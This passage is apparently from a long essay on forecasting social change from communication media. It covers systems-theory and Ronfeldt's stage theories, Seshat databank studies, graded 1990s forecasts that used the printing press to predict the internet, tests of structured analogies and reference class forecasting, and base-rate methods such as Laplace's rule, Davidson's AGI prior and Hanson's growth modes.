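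Tække's picture is clearer than Baecker's, but it is hard to see what would refute it. In 2021 the European Union proposed a law that sorted uses of AI by risk. Tække takes this as a sign that even the most critical of the large political powers now believes that computers regulate human affairs better than people do. If a law restricting algorithms is evidence that algorithms rule, the absence of such a law could hardly be evidence against it. He also says that the new form is growing unacknowledged beneath the old ones, and that functions, hierarchies and segments all still exist, so the survival of independent courts and markets can't count against him either.

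Other followers of Luhmann see no new form of society. Lars Qvortrup and Armin Nassehi both used his theory in books on digital society, and neither proposed a successor to functional differentiation. The theory is therefore compatible with forecasts of a new form based on networks, a new form based on algorithms, or no new form, so choosing between them requires other grounds.

### Ronfeldt's tribes, institutions, markets and networks

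David Ronfeldt, a social scientist at the American policy research organisation RAND, proposed a rival series in *Tribes, Institutions, Markets, Networks* (1996). He argued that four forms underlie all societies. Tribes give people an identity. Institutions, meaning hierarchies such as armies, churches and states, provide administration. Markets handle exchanges too complicated for officials to direct, and networks let many separate organisations act together without a common superior.

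In this scheme, societies add forms instead of replacing them. Each form leaves a problem that the next one can solve. Tribes are bad at governing a conquered people, monarchies could not set workable prices for long-distance trade, and markets create inequalities that they don't correct. Ronfeldt claimed that societies combining more forms had regularly overtaken those with fewer. He attributed the failure of communist economies to their attempt to do without the market.

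He forecast that fax machines, email and online conferences would let campaigning organisations coordinate over long distances, so civil society would gain power relative to governments and companies. States would lose some of their scope but grow stronger within what remained. The societies that combined all four forms would lead in the twenty-first century, though the change might take decades to mature. He called technology an "essential but not sufficient condition" and noted that a rising form may itself create demand for the technology it uses.

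Side by side, the two series agree about the beginning and the end and disagree about most of what lies between.

| Medium | Form in Luhmann's and Baecker's series | Form in Ronfeldt's series |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Tribes | Tribes, along with early picture-signs |
| Writing | Strata | Institutions |
| Printing | Functional systems | Institutions |
| Telegraph, telephone and radio | None of their own | Markets |
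| Computers and email | Networks | Networks |

In Luhmann's theory, the printing press helped to break up a society ruled from the top, whereas in Ronfeldt's it helped hierarchies such as the absolutist state to mature. Someone who expects AI to do what printing did could therefore derive opposite forecasts about central authority from the two theories. They also disagree on what counts as a form. Luhmann treats social rank as a whole stage, while Ronfeldt treats class as a by-product of his four forms. The market is a stage for Ronfeldt but only one of several functional systems for Luhmann.

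Ronfeldt's dates are also a problem. He describes England and the United States as market societies from the eighteenth century, but the electric telegraph was not in commercial use until about 1840. It could have extended markets, as he also says, but it cannot have been essential to their rise in those two countries.

### A return instead of a new stage

Lars Ole Sauerberg, a literary scholar at the University of Southern Denmark, called the age of print the "Gutenberg parenthesis", an interruption that began in the fifteenth century and is now ending. His colleague Thomas Pettitt developed the idea. Before print, performers and scribes freely reworked the songs, stories and plays they inherited. Print encouraged people to think of a text as one author's finished and unalterable property. Online, people again sample, remix and add to what others have made. Pettitt therefore expected habits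 from before Gutenberg to return, supported by much more powerful technology.

The journalism professor Jeff Jarvis popularized the phrase "Gutenberg parenthesis" by using it as a book title. In the World Economic Forum's *The Gutenberg Parenthesis*, he notes that early readers distrusted pamphlets because anybody could print one and its origin was often unclear, so they relied on people they knew. He sees a similarity to social media posts but does not claim that history repeats itself.

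The Gutenberg parenthesis is a claim about how people treat texts, not about how a society divides authority or work, so it could be true whether or not a new social form is emerging. As a forecast, it rests on a single interruption, with no other case to show how such interruptions end. The period also has no clear start or end, since people kept copying texts by hand long after Gutenberg, and courts and scientific journals still depend on fixed texts with named authors. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that online writing has brought back some older habits in popular culture.

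### Tests on hundreds of societies

Sweeping historical sequences like these usually rest on examples the theorist picked. Researchers for the Seshat Global History Databank record the same features for societies in many parts of the world, century by century, so that others can test general claims without relying on such examples.

Peter Turchin and colleagues used it in a 2018 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* to compare 414 societies from 30 regions over the last 10,000 years. They reduced 51 variables to nine characteristics, among them population, territory, levels of hierarchy, government, money, writing and kinds of text, and ran a principal component analysis, which looks for the combination of measures on which cases differ most. Among people, for example, height, weight and shoe size tend to rise together, so a single "size" score captures much of the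 difference between people. Among the societies, a single score captured about three-quarters of the variation in all nine characteristics.

The result shows that large populations, officials, money and writing tend to occur together, in regions that had little contact with one another. This modestly supports a link between communication and social organisation, but not the idea of distinct stages, because a single scale ranks societies from less to more complex without showing where one form ends and another begins. Some correlation among the variables was also likely because the researchers chose them as signs of complexity. A correlation between writing and government cannot show which produced the other.

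In *Scale and Information-Processing Thresholds in Holocene Social Evolution* (2020), Jaeweon Shin and colleagues used the same databank to study the order in which societies changed. They found that societies at first developed mainly by growing in population and territory. Past a certain size, the Scale Threshold, most further development came in handling information and in economic tools such as money. Societies that crossed a later Information Threshold could then grow in size again. Shin and colleagues suggested that this might help explain why some societies collapsed without any visible outside cause.

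This is the best quantitative evidence for anything like Luhmann's mechanism, since better ways of handling information seem to have removed a limit on organisation. But growth in size came first, which fits the sequence in *Media Revolutions and other Revolutions* better than the view that a new medium starts the process. The evidence also concerns writing and record-keeping in mostly pre-industrial societies, so the two studies provide little evidence about printing and none about computers.

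A third Seshat study had a serious error in its analysis. In *Complex Societies Precede Moralizing Gods Throughout World History* (2019), published in *Nature*, Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues asked whether belief in gods who punish wrongdoing helped societies to grow large. They reported that such beliefs appeared only after societies had become complex, typically at around a million people. Bret Beheim and colleagues then found that the databank had no information for 61% of the entries on moralising gods, mostly in the smaller and earlier societies. The analysis had counted those gaps as evidence that the belief was absent.

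When Beheim's group used only the known values, or estimated the missing ones by standard methods, the gods came before the growth instead of after it. Whitehouse and his colleagues retracted the paper in 2021, but they continued to defend its main conclusion and later published a new analysis supporting it. The error does not affect the 2018 and 2020 studies, which did not use the data on gods.

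People without writing leave few traces of what they believed or how they settled disputes. If a historian takes the lack of evidence to mean that these beliefs and institutions did not exist, they will appear to begin when writing does, and writing will seem to have caused them. This mistake matters for every theory that ties social change to writing.

### What could count against a series?

Luhmann's and Baecker's series has only four media, and so only four supposed transitions. The one that followed speech left no records, and the one that followed computers is unfinished, which leaves writing and printing. Several peoples invented writing independently, so there is some chance of comparing its effects across societies. But on Luhmann's account, functional differentiation followed printing essentially once, in Europe.

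Theorists also chose the boundaries after they knew the outcome. Radio and television changed communication enormously, yet Tække finds that they strengthened functional differentiation and brought no new form of society. That should count as a failure of the rule that a new primary medium brings a new society. Baecker avoids the problem by classing television as a secondary invention and grouping electricity with the computer. This doesn't help a forecaster decide whether AI is a primary or secondary medium, because the only clear mark of a primary medium is that a new form of society followed it.

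Luhmann also made bolder claims, such as that every stratified society had writing at its disposal. A single exception would refute this. The Inca had a hereditary nobility and ruled a large empire, but they kept their records on knotted cords. Luhmann's defenders could reply that the cords were a kind of writing, but to be convincing they would need a definition of writing that doesn't depend on how the society using it was organised.

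Defenders of Luhmann answer more generally that his theory is meant to explain, not to predict. Leydesdorff (2009), in *'Interaction' versus 'action' in Luhmann's sociology of communication*, reads it mainly as a framework for forming hypotheses, which researchers then have to check. He connects this with an older dispute between Marx, who wanted to predict from historical action, and Max Weber, who wanted to understand what actions meant. Researchers can also use such a framework to ask why something did *not* happen. They could ask, for example, what kept centuries of printed books in China from producing the criticism that Luhmann saw in Europe, and the civil service examinations are one place to look.

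The reply is a fair defense of Luhmann, who only hinted at a society after the modern one. It is a weaker defense of Baecker, Tække and Ronfeldt, who all made forecasts. Even an explanation has to rule out some outcomes, or it would fit any history equally well.

Smaller claims taken from these theories can be tested without knowing what form of society comes next. Tække argues that education is losing its independence as software brings in standards from business and politics, and his *AI som intelligens og kommunikation* again uses education as its example for AI. A researcher could record who sets the criteria for marks and admissions in a group of schools before and some years after they adopt such software, and compare them with schools that did not adopt it. If teachers and examiners still set the criteria, the claim would be wrong for those schools.

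## How did forecasts that used the printing press for the internet turn out?

In the 1990s several writers used the printing press to forecast the effects of the internet, and enough time has passed to check their forecasts. The most detailed attempt was *The Information Age and the Printing Press* (1998) by James Dewar of RAND. It drew four conclusions from the precedent and projected how many American homes would have computers in 2010. Dewar had spent four weeks on the paper and called it "speculation of the highest order".

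### One precedent and a list of parallels

Dewar divided people who forecast the information age into three camps. Technologists such as Bill Gates reasoned from what the machines could do. Inventors such as Steve Jobs tried to make the future instead of predicting it. Historians looked for parallels in the past, and Dewar put himself with them.

His premise was that the press was the first true one-to-many medium and that networked computers were the first true many-to-many medium. He knew of exceptions to both claims. Public speaking and handwriting had arguably reached many people before Gutenberg, and he admitted to hiding behind the word "true". Ordinary people could buy radio transmitters in the 1920s and citizens' band radios in the 1970s, but limited airwaves and government regulation kept both from spreading widely. Setting these cases aside left him with the printing press as the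 only precedent.

He then listed things that each medium let people do with knowledge.

| Task | Manuscripts | Print | Networked computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving and updating | Copies that drifted apart | Identical copies that readers helped to correct | A shared text that many people keep up to date |
| Finding | Memory | Indexes, title pages and page numbers | Searching whole texts |
| Owning | Loose attribution to an author | Printers' privileges, then copyright | Unknown |
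| Learning | Listening | Reading | Interacting, as a "user" |

Dewar required a link to social change only for printing. For networks, it was enough that they let people do something new, because nobody in 1998 could see what would come of it. Dewar was honest about that limit, but the rule left out what the forecast most needed, a mechanism by which networks would cause similar changes. Dewar hoped to make up for this with quantity, writing that more parallels would make similar effects more likely, but a long list of similarities can't supply a missing cause.

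One forecast on the list was strikingly accurate. Dewar described a reference work that would link to further material, that readers would constantly correct, and that only a large group could write efficiently. Wikipedia, which opened in 2001, fits that description closely. His evidence came from Usenet, a network of online discussion groups whose members wrote and revised lists of answers to common questions. He had seen people use the mathematics group's list to follow the progress of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. So his best forecast came from watching what early users were already doing, which is closer to the technologists' method than to the historians'.

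He did worse on copyright. "Copyrighting will not work on networked computers," he wrote, relying on the essayist John Perry Barlow, who expected ethics and encryption to largely replace the law. Copying did become easy and common, but copyright survived, and within a few years Apple was selling songs online through iTunes.

### The projection for 2010

Dewar also had to show that networks would last, since a fad was unlikely to reorganise society. At the growth rates of the time, the whole world would have been online before 2010. He distrusted that projection and instead offered a deliberately cautious estimate for the United States. The official figures below come from File (2013), *Computer and Internet Use in the United States*, a Census Bureau report.

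| Share of US households | Computer at home | Internet at home |
|---|---|---|
| Dewar's figure for the time of writing | 28% | 11% |
| Dewar's projection for 2010 | about 50% | 30% |
| Official figure, 1997 | 36.6% | 18.0% |
| Official figure, 2000 | 51.0% | 41.5% |
| Official figure, 2010 | 76.7% | 71.1% |

Americans reached the levels he projected for 2010 about ten years early. NTIA's *Falling Through the Net*, a federal report, shows that a quarter of households were online at the end of 1998. By August 2000 the share was 41.5%, according to ACHR News' *Most U.S. Households Have PCs* (2000). Part of the error came from his starting figures, which were well below the official ones for 1997. He also left connection speed out of the projection, and by October 2010 more than 68% of households had broadband, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce.

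He correctly expected white and Asian households, the well-off and college graduates to have more than their share of computers and internet connections. In 2010, 82.6% of Asian households and 74.9% of non-Hispanic white households were online, compared with 59.1% of Hispanic and 58.1% of black households. The share was 89.2% for households headed by a college graduate and 35.5% for those headed by someone who had not finished high school. But even the black and Hispanic shares were nearly twice what he had projected for the whole country.

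The projection was correct as a minimum, but as an estimate of internet access it was less than half the true figure. Anyone can measure that error and learn from it. One lesson is that Dewar overcorrected for the usual enthusiasm about new technology.

### Grading the four conclusions

The conclusions that Dewar drew from the press are much harder to mark.

| Conclusion | Grade | Why |
|---|---|---|
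| Change will be as dramatic as in early modern Europe | Too vague | No measure and no date |
| Unintended consequences will dominate | Too vague | No way to weigh them against intended ones |
| The full effects will take decades to appear | Borne out so far | But no test of when they are "full" |
| The internet should stay unregulated | Advice, so neither true nor false | The historical claim behind it is too vague |

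Dewar expected networks to bring change on the scale of the Reformation, the Renaissance and the Scientific Revolution. Historians can measure the Reformation by counting the cities that changed their church, but Dewar named no institution whose members or powers could be counted to test his forecast. By the end of the paper he had softened the claim to say that networks "could" produce profound cultural changes. A weaker claim, that networks were not a fad and would affect most people's lives, has plainly come true, but the household figures show this without the comparison to printing.

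Dewar had good examples of unintended consequences. The US Defense Department's research agency built ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, so that researchers could use distant computers, but by its second year they were mostly using it for mail. Physicists in Europe designed the World Wide Web for their own documents. Dewar also listed abuses that are now familiar: viruses, mass advertising, people who start quarrels for fun, and people who publish an enemy's address and invite strangers to harass him. All of this was already happening when he wrote, so these were observations, not forecasts. He also thought that every successful technology has unintended consequences. If so, finding more of them online doesn't show that the internet resembles the printing press. To say that they "dominate", someone would have to weigh them against the intentions of everybody who uses the network. His one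 concrete candidate for the future was Java, a programming language first meant for household gadgets, which some people thought would bring down Microsoft but which did not.

Dewar's third conclusion, that the full effects would take decades to see, has held up best. Nearly three decades later, people still argue about what the internet has done to politics, childhood and work. But defenders of this conclusion can always say that more time is needed, and in some trades it was clear who had lost out much sooner than Dewar supposed.

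Dewar based his advice about regulation on the claim that the countries that regulated printing least gained the most. The histories of China, Korea and the Ottoman Empire do not fit that pattern neatly. He also did not say how to measure regulation of the internet or the gains from not regulating it.

### Builder and the nation-state

Dewar's colleague Carl Builder made a bolder forecast in the journal *Futures* in 1993. In Dewar's summary, Builder argued that information technology could bring down the power of the nation-state, as the press had helped bring down the power of the Catholic Church. So far this has not happened. Governments still tax, police and fight wars, and many now regulate the companies that run the networks.

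Someone defending Builder could point out that Luther's theses came 67 years after Gutenberg started work. On that schedule, nobody could call the forecast wrong until about the middle of this century.

A deeper problem is that these forecasts compare the modern state to the Church. Dewar himself thought that printing, through its effects on religion and science, had arguably helped European nation-states become world powers, and Ronfeldt believed that it strengthened absolutist monarchies. The press therefore weakened one central authority while others grew stronger. A forecaster can't tell from the comparison whether the modern state is more like the Church or the authorities that gained power.

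Others expected cheap communication to undermine dictatorships in particular. Turner (2019) recalls in *Machine Politics* that in 1989 Ronald Reagan predicted that "the David of the microchip" would bring down the Goliath of totalitarianism. The Berlin Wall fell a few months later, which must have looked like confirmation. In *The Analog City and the Digital City*, Sacasas (2020) describes similar praise for Facebook and Twitter during the Arab revolts of 2011, and a widespread feeling after the 2016 American election that such optimism had been naive. The collapse of one set of regimes soon after a new technology appeared was weak evidence of what the technology would do elsewhere.

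### Shirky and the newspapers

Clay Shirky, who taught at New York University, drew on a different part of Eisenstein's work in his essay *Newspapers and Thinking the Unthinkable* (2009). He focused on the middle of the printing revolution, around 1500, when readers could compare Aristotle with the physician Galen, found that they disagreed, and no longer knew whom to trust. He concluded that in a revolution, old institutions break faster than people can replace them, and nobody can tell at the time which experiments will matter. For example, the Venetian printer Aldus Manutius made books smaller, which seemed a minor change but made them cheaper and easier to carry, and so widened the market for every publisher. Shirky compared this to craigslist, a classified advertising website that looked unimportant in 1996 and later covered hundreds of cities.

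He forecast that no general model would replace the newspaper, and that for some decades journalism would be a patchwork of special cases involving amateurs, sponsors and charitable grants. His reasons were economic. Presses cost so much that most towns ended up with one dominant paper, which advertisers had to use. Their money paid for foreign reporting that they had no particular wish to support. That subsidy ended once a shop or someone selling a bicycle could reach buyers online.

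That argument explains newspapers' trouble without reference to the fifteenth century, and it has held up well. Shirky was too dismissive about charging readers, though. He cited two failed attempts by the *New York Times*, but the paper tried again in 2011 and now has millions of digital subscribers. Most local papers have had no such success, so the *Times*'s success counts against his tone more than against his claim that there was no general solution.

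Shirky's historical pattern is less well supported than his economics. Scribes went on copying books for more than a century after Gutenberg, so old arrangements do not always break quickly. Beckett (2009), in *Thinking the thinkable*, asked whether Shirky's use of the past was trite or profound, and reported that some readers thought he had said nothing new. The history mainly helped him persuade people in the trade, who kept asking what would replace newspapers. The example of 1500 made it easier to accept that nothing might replace them for a long time.

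In a talk at Harvard that September, published by Nieman Lab (2009), Shirky predicted that medium-sized cities and towns would slide into "relative corruption" as reporting on officials went into a "long trough". Researchers could test this by comparing the number of officials convicted in cities that lost their daily paper with the number in similar cities that kept one, much as Dittmar compared cities with and without presses. Shirky named a kind of place, an outcome and a direction, which neither Dewar nor Builder did in their largest claims.

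### What Eisenstein made of the internet

Eisenstein was more cautious than the people who borrowed from her. In her 2005 afterword, *Revisiting the Printing Revolution*, she recalled that when she finished her original book, the innovation she had in mind was the photocopier. Newer media had since made readers curious about precedents, which kept her work in print longer than she expected.

The same afterword compares Venice, which had a dense cluster of printing shops, to Silicon Valley. *Before Zuckerberg, Gutenberg* (Murphy 2020, republished by Nextgov) reports this comparison, along with conversations in which she spoke of a "start-up" culture among early printers, many of whom failed. These remarks describe well how a young industry behaves when entry is cheap, but they don't forecast how such an industry affects society.

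When Murphy joked to Eisenstein that things had taken only 500 years to settle down after Gutenberg, she replied, "Have they?" If she was right to doubt it, the effects of printing are still unfolding, and Dewar's third conclusion has no end point. She also disliked apocalyptic writing about runaway technology, and in the second edition of her shorter book she argued that the processes printing set in motion would probably continue despite newer media. Theorists of the Gutenberg parenthesis instead expected a return to habits from before print.

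### Why the press became the standard precedent

The comparison with the printing press is older than the public internet. The Canadian critic Marshall McLuhan announced the end of the age of print in *The Gutenberg Galaxy* (1962), and by the 1990s the analogy was available to writers on computers. They could have chosen the telegraph, the telephone, radio or television instead.

The comparison with the printing press is appealing partly because it is vague. A press is a small object that anyone can picture, yet people credit it with changes in religion, science, law, politics and trade, and a writer can invoke all of these without committing to one. The historian Leo Marx noticed something similar in the word "technology", which came into general use for things like railways, where the engine was only a small part of a system that included tracks, companies, trained workers and standard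 time. "The printing press" likewise refers to both a machine and a whole social order, so a comparison with it can seem precise while conveying very little.

The comparison with the printing press also helps to sell investments and books. A company that tells investors a revolution is coming implies that it knows where the money will be, whereas gradual change that depends on laws and habits is harder to sell to them. Publishers like famous names on covers. Asa Briggs and Peter Burke subtitled their history of the media "From Gutenberg to the Internet", though they write near the start that there was no clean break at Gutenberg. For scholars of literature and media, treating the computer as a descendant of the press makes it a communications device, which they know how to study, but leaves out its other origins, such as calculating machines.

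None of this makes the comparison wrong, but its popularity is not evidence that it is right. Dewar continued to defend it on other grounds. In *The cultural consequences of printing and the internet* (2007), he and Ang argued that print was a better guide to policy than radio, the telephone, television or the video recorder. One of their reasons was that if the internet had anything like the impact of the press, it would be far more important than these modern media, so getting policy right early could be crucial. That is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but choosing the press as a precedent because its effects were large is selection on the outcome.

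Television would have been a better guide to at least one development, the concentration of internet use. By 2017 most people's use had narrowed to a few sites and apps, whose owners needed to keep advertisers happy and were tightening their rules about content. *Facebook Rules*, a post by the technology critic Nicholas Carr on his blog Rough Type, compares this to the history of television in reverse, with the free-for-all first and prime time afterwards. Dewar's premise still held technically, since anyone connected could address everyone else, but he had not asked who would decide which messages people saw.

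## Do historical analogies make forecasts more accurate?

Dewar's record comes from one forecaster with one precedent, so it can't show whether analogies help in general. A fair test needs many forecasts of events with known outcomes, some made with analogies and some without. In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2004), Green and Armstrong describe what they believed was the first such test of a structured method. Their 2007 published version has the same main figures.

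### Eight disguised conflicts

The two researchers wrote short accounts of eight real disputes, including a nurses' pay claim, a hostile takeover bid and a quarrel between neighbouring countries over a dam. They disguised details where necessary so that participants would not recognise the cases. Each account came with three to six possible outcomes. They emailed the accounts to people with expertise in conflicts or forecasting and asked some of them only to pick the most likely outcome.

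Others listed as many similar cases as they could think of, noted how each resembled the dispute and how it differed, and rated the similarity from 0 to 10. They then chose the possible outcome of the dispute that was closest to what had happened in each case. The researchers took the outcome chosen for the highest-rated case as the expert's forecast. In a sample questionnaire, an expert compared the takeover bid with a bank takeover (rated 8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3), so the researchers based the forecast on the bank takeover.

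The table gives the share of correct forecasts, averaged across the eight disputes.

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Picking an outcome at random | 28% |
| Unaided expert judgement | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all experts | 46% |
| Experts who knew one similar case | 38% |
| Experts who knew two or more | 56% |
| Two or more, with direct experience of the closest | 60% |

Analogies did better than unaided judgement in seven of the eight disputes. In the dam dispute, forecasts were right 92% of the time with analogies and 50% without. The exception was the nurses' claim, where unaided experts were right 73% of the time and those using analogies 57%. Both methods did worse on the takeover than the 25% expected from guessing. Analogies gave the right answer in 8% of attempts and unaided judgement in none.

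Knowing the particular precedent mattered more than general experience. Forecasts were 49% accurate when the expert, or someone close to the expert, had lived through the closest case, and 37% accurate when the expert knew of it only secondhand. People with five or more years in conflict management did slightly worse than those with fewer. Experts overruled their own analogies in 22 forecasts and were right in 25% of them, while following the analogies would have been right in 45%.

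An important weakness of the experiment is that Green and Armstrong did not assign people to methods at random, and fewer people completed the longer questionnaire. Experts who can recall two close precedents may know more about the subject, and so might have forecast well without any procedure. The 60% figure also comes from only 23 forecasts.

A later test, *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events* (Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues, 2014), found a smaller benefit. Fifty-five experts made forecasts about two government schemes in an EU country, a subsidy for students' laptops and free internet-safety training for parents. They estimated, for example, the share of eligible students who would buy a laptop and the number of weeks before half had joined. Twenty used unaided judgement, and twenty used a simpler form of structured analogies in which they made the final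 forecast themselves.

The average error was 95% of the true value with unaided judgement and 87% with analogies, an improvement of 8.4%. But the analogy group did worse on two of the five questions, and its overall advantage came from the question about weeks. Without that question, its average error was 72%, against 65% for unaided judgement. Ten other experts made anonymous forecasts and revised them after seeing a summary of the group's answers, which cut the error by 27%. Five more shared their analogies over dinner and agreed on a forecast, which cut the error by 54.4%. But those five were all highly expert and produced only one forecast per question, so the result is weak evidence about discussion in general. In the earlier study, experts who consulted others did no better than those who worked alone. *Superforecasting reality check* (Katsagounos, Thomakos and colleagues, 2020) reported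 that extra training in structured analogies improved forecasts.

These results support using several close precedents. They give less support to forecasts from the printing press, which lack almost everything that seemed to help in the experiments. The experts in those experiments chose from a short list of outcomes, and many could draw on disputes they had seen themselves. Forecasters seldom list the possible outcomes for AI before choosing one, nobody alive saw how printing changed Europe, and historians still disagree about its effects.

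### Why past projects predict new ones

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was once on a team writing a new curriculum for Israeli high schools. Its members estimated that the work would take 18 to 30 months. When asked how similar teams had fared, the team's curriculum expert recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He thought the present team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and took eight years.

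Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, uses this story to explain reference class forecasting, which he developed from the work of Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Planners usually take the inside view. They think about their own project, its resources and its obstacles, and imagine how the work will go. The outside view ignores those details and asks what happened to similar projects. The method has three steps:

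1. Find a class of past projects, broad enough to give meaningful statistics and narrow enough to be comparable.
2. Work out how their outcomes were distributed.
3. Place the new project in that distribution.

Transport projects show how much the record of similar past projects can change a forecast. Rail projects cost on average 44.7% more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 33.8% more, and roads 20.4% more. Rail passenger numbers fell short of forecasts by an average of 51.4%. If a planner estimates that a railway will cost £100 million, adjusting for the average overrun raises the estimate to about £145 million, and the spread of past overruns shows how much more to hold in reserve. The British Department for Transport adopted this method, called reference class forecasting, for large projects in 2004, and *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) applies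 it to roads there.

The outside view works for railways partly because their planners keep underestimating costs. Flyvbjerg found that cost forecasts had not become more accurate over 70 years, and he blames optimism and the temptation to understate costs to win funding. The results of past projects also reflect problems that nobody foresaw, such as bad ground or a bankrupt contractor, so a forecaster can allow for such problems without imagining them.

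People often object to comparisons with past cases by saying their own is different. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) calls this uniqueness bias. A city's first metro may be unique locally, but dozens of other cities have built one. It is harder to answer the objection this way for AI, because nobody can look up how other civilisations fared when they introduced it.

The method's supporters acknowledge such limits. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) concedes that the outside view may miss extreme outcomes beyond all precedent, and calls the choice of reference class a matter of "both art and science". Flyvbjerg adds that the choice becomes harder when the technology is new and unfamiliar. Past changes in knowledge technology are also hard to measure. A railway's final bill can be compared with its budget, but there is no agreed measure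 of how far printing reorganised a society.

### Counting centuries with Laplace's rule

It is still possible to calculate a base rate for such changes, meaning how often they have happened. Laplace's rule, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, estimates the chance that something will happen in the next trial from how often it has happened so far:

chance in the next trial = (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

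In this formula, n is the number of past trials and s is the number in which the event occurred. The rule assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, that trials don't affect each other, and that before any evidence every value of that chance is equally likely. In effect, it adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. Without them, it would assign a chance of zero to any event that had never happened.

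Each century counts as a trial, and a century that brought a transformative knowledge technology counts as a success. The lists in the table are only illustrations, and a historian could defend many others.

| Centuries counted | Centuries that count as successes | Calculation | Chance for the next century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52, since writing began | 3: writing, printing, networked computing | 4 ÷ 54 | 7% |
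| 6, since 1400 | 2: printing, networked computing | 3 ÷ 8 | 38% |
| 6, since 1400 | 4: printing, newspapers and journals, the telegraph, networked computing | 5 ÷ 8 | 63% |

Moving the starting date to 1400 raises the estimate from 7% to 38% with the same list of technologies. Adding newspapers with scientific journals, and then the telegraph, raises it to 63%. Dating printing from seventh-century China instead of Gutenberg leaves only one success since 1400 on the shorter list and lowers the estimate to 25%. The arithmetic is correct in every case, so the differences come from the choice of reference class.

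Neither starting date is neutral, because the first count begins with a success, the appearance of writing, and the other begins just before Gutenberg. The assumption of a constant chance is also doubtful, since far more people were inventing things in the twentieth century than in the twentieth century BCE. Even a perfect list would let us estimate only the chance that such a technology arrives, not its effects, which differed between Korea and Germany for the same technology.

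### Davidson's prior for advanced AI

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied a more careful form of this reasoning for Open Philanthropy. He wanted a starting probability, or prior, for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than a human would cost. No one had yet developed AGI, so he had no past successes to count. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains that his framework treats the development of AGI as a series of trials, each of which may succeed or fail. In the simplest version, each year of research is one trial, starting in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field.

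Laplace's rule has an odd consequence here. Before any trials, s and n are both zero and the formula gives one half, so the rule implies that researchers had an even chance of building AGI in their first year. Davidson therefore combined the record of failure with a separate judgement about the chance of success in the first trial. In the simplest version, if that chance was 1 in k, and n years have passed without success, the chance of success within the next m years is:

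m ÷ (n + m + k − 1)

By the end of 2020 there had been 64 years without AGI. Under Laplace's rule, which sets the first-year chance at 1 in 2, the chance of AGI in the 16 years to the end of 2036 is 16 ÷ 81, or about 20%. If the first-year chance was 1 in 300, it is 16 ÷ 379, or about 4%. Both calculations use the same record of failures, so the difference comes entirely from the judgement about the first year.

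Davidson's *Report on semi-informative priors* (2021) gives a central estimate of about an 8% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18% under other plausible assumptions. Its estimate for 2100 is 20%, with a range of 5% to 35%. Davidson also tried counting researcher-years or computing power as trials instead of calendar years. Both had been growing fast, so these trials accumulate more quickly than calendar years and raise the chance of an early success.

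A LessWrong commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the method "useless", objecting that it had no clear first trial and so its probability meant nothing. The choice of first trial is the weakest number in the model, but the objection goes too far. Forecasters can still use the framework to find which judgement makes them disagree, and a wide range such as 1% to 18% accurately reflects how little the record settles. The prior is only a starting point because it deliberately left out how capable the AI systems of its day were. Later forecasters have to adjust it for what those systems and later ones have been able to do.

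### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson fitted curves to estimates of two million years of world product, the total value of what people produce. Three growth modes, each with a regular doubling time, described the series well: hunting, farming and industry. Each mode increased world product by a factor of a few hundred and grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. From these transitions, he inferred that a new mode might appear within the next century, with a doubling time "measured in days, not years".

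In a short message to an online discussion list, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) put the doubling time of the industrial economy at 15 years and said that this mode of growth had lasted about a century. Earlier modes gave way after growth by a factor of a few hundred, which is about eight doublings (2⁸ = 256). Eight doublings of 15 years take 120 years, so by this rough estimate the industrial mode is close to the point at which earlier ones gave way. A mode a hundred times faster would double in about 55 days (15 years ÷ 100).

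The 1998 message forecast a milder transition, within about 50 years, to an economy that doubles every one month to four years. Growth would be less than four times as fast as it is now if the economy doubled every four years, and 180 times as fast if it doubled every month. Within about two years, Hanson had changed his forecast to a doubling time of days, though he was describing the same history.

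Hanson's series contains only two transitions between modes, one to farming and one to industry, so its pattern rests on just two ratios. The figures for early periods are also uncertain. He relied mainly on the economist Brad De Long's estimates, which joined output series to older population series, and revised them to reflect newer estimates of prehistoric population. A different formula, the sum of four exponential curves, fitted the same data well. Karnofsky points out in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* that growth might instead have accelerated continuously, with no separate modes, in which case there would be no regular interval after which to expect a new one.

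History still supports a much weaker conclusion, that it would be rash to rule out another large acceleration in growth. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* argues for this from what it calls an ignorance perspective, because growth has sped up greatly over history and nobody fully understands why. Neither this argument nor Karnofsky's appeal to the agricultural and industrial revolutions supports a particular date, and Hanson wrote only that his results "weakly" suggested a new mode.

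### The dispute over the outside view

Hanson believed he was applying reference class forecasting to civilisation, as it is applied to curricula. In "Outside View of Singularity", a June 2008 post on his blog *Overcoming Bias*, he argued that nearly all writing about a technological "singularity", a sudden and enormous change caused by machines, took the inside view. Writers imagined in detail how it might happen and forgot how quickly errors accumulate in such reasoning. He proposed looking instead at past transitions to faster growth and counted perhaps four: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about two million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago.

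Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, had already rejected this kind of reasoning in 2005. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a message to a mailing list, he accepted the outside view when a forecaster could find out what happened the last dozen times someone tried nearly the same thing. "Selecting analogies to support your argument is a whole different ballgame," he wrote. He responded to the 2008 post with a parable in which Plato insists that death is just like sleep and that outside views always win, and concludes that souls live on in the house of Hades. Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias, complaining that Yudkowsky had avoided plain speaking.

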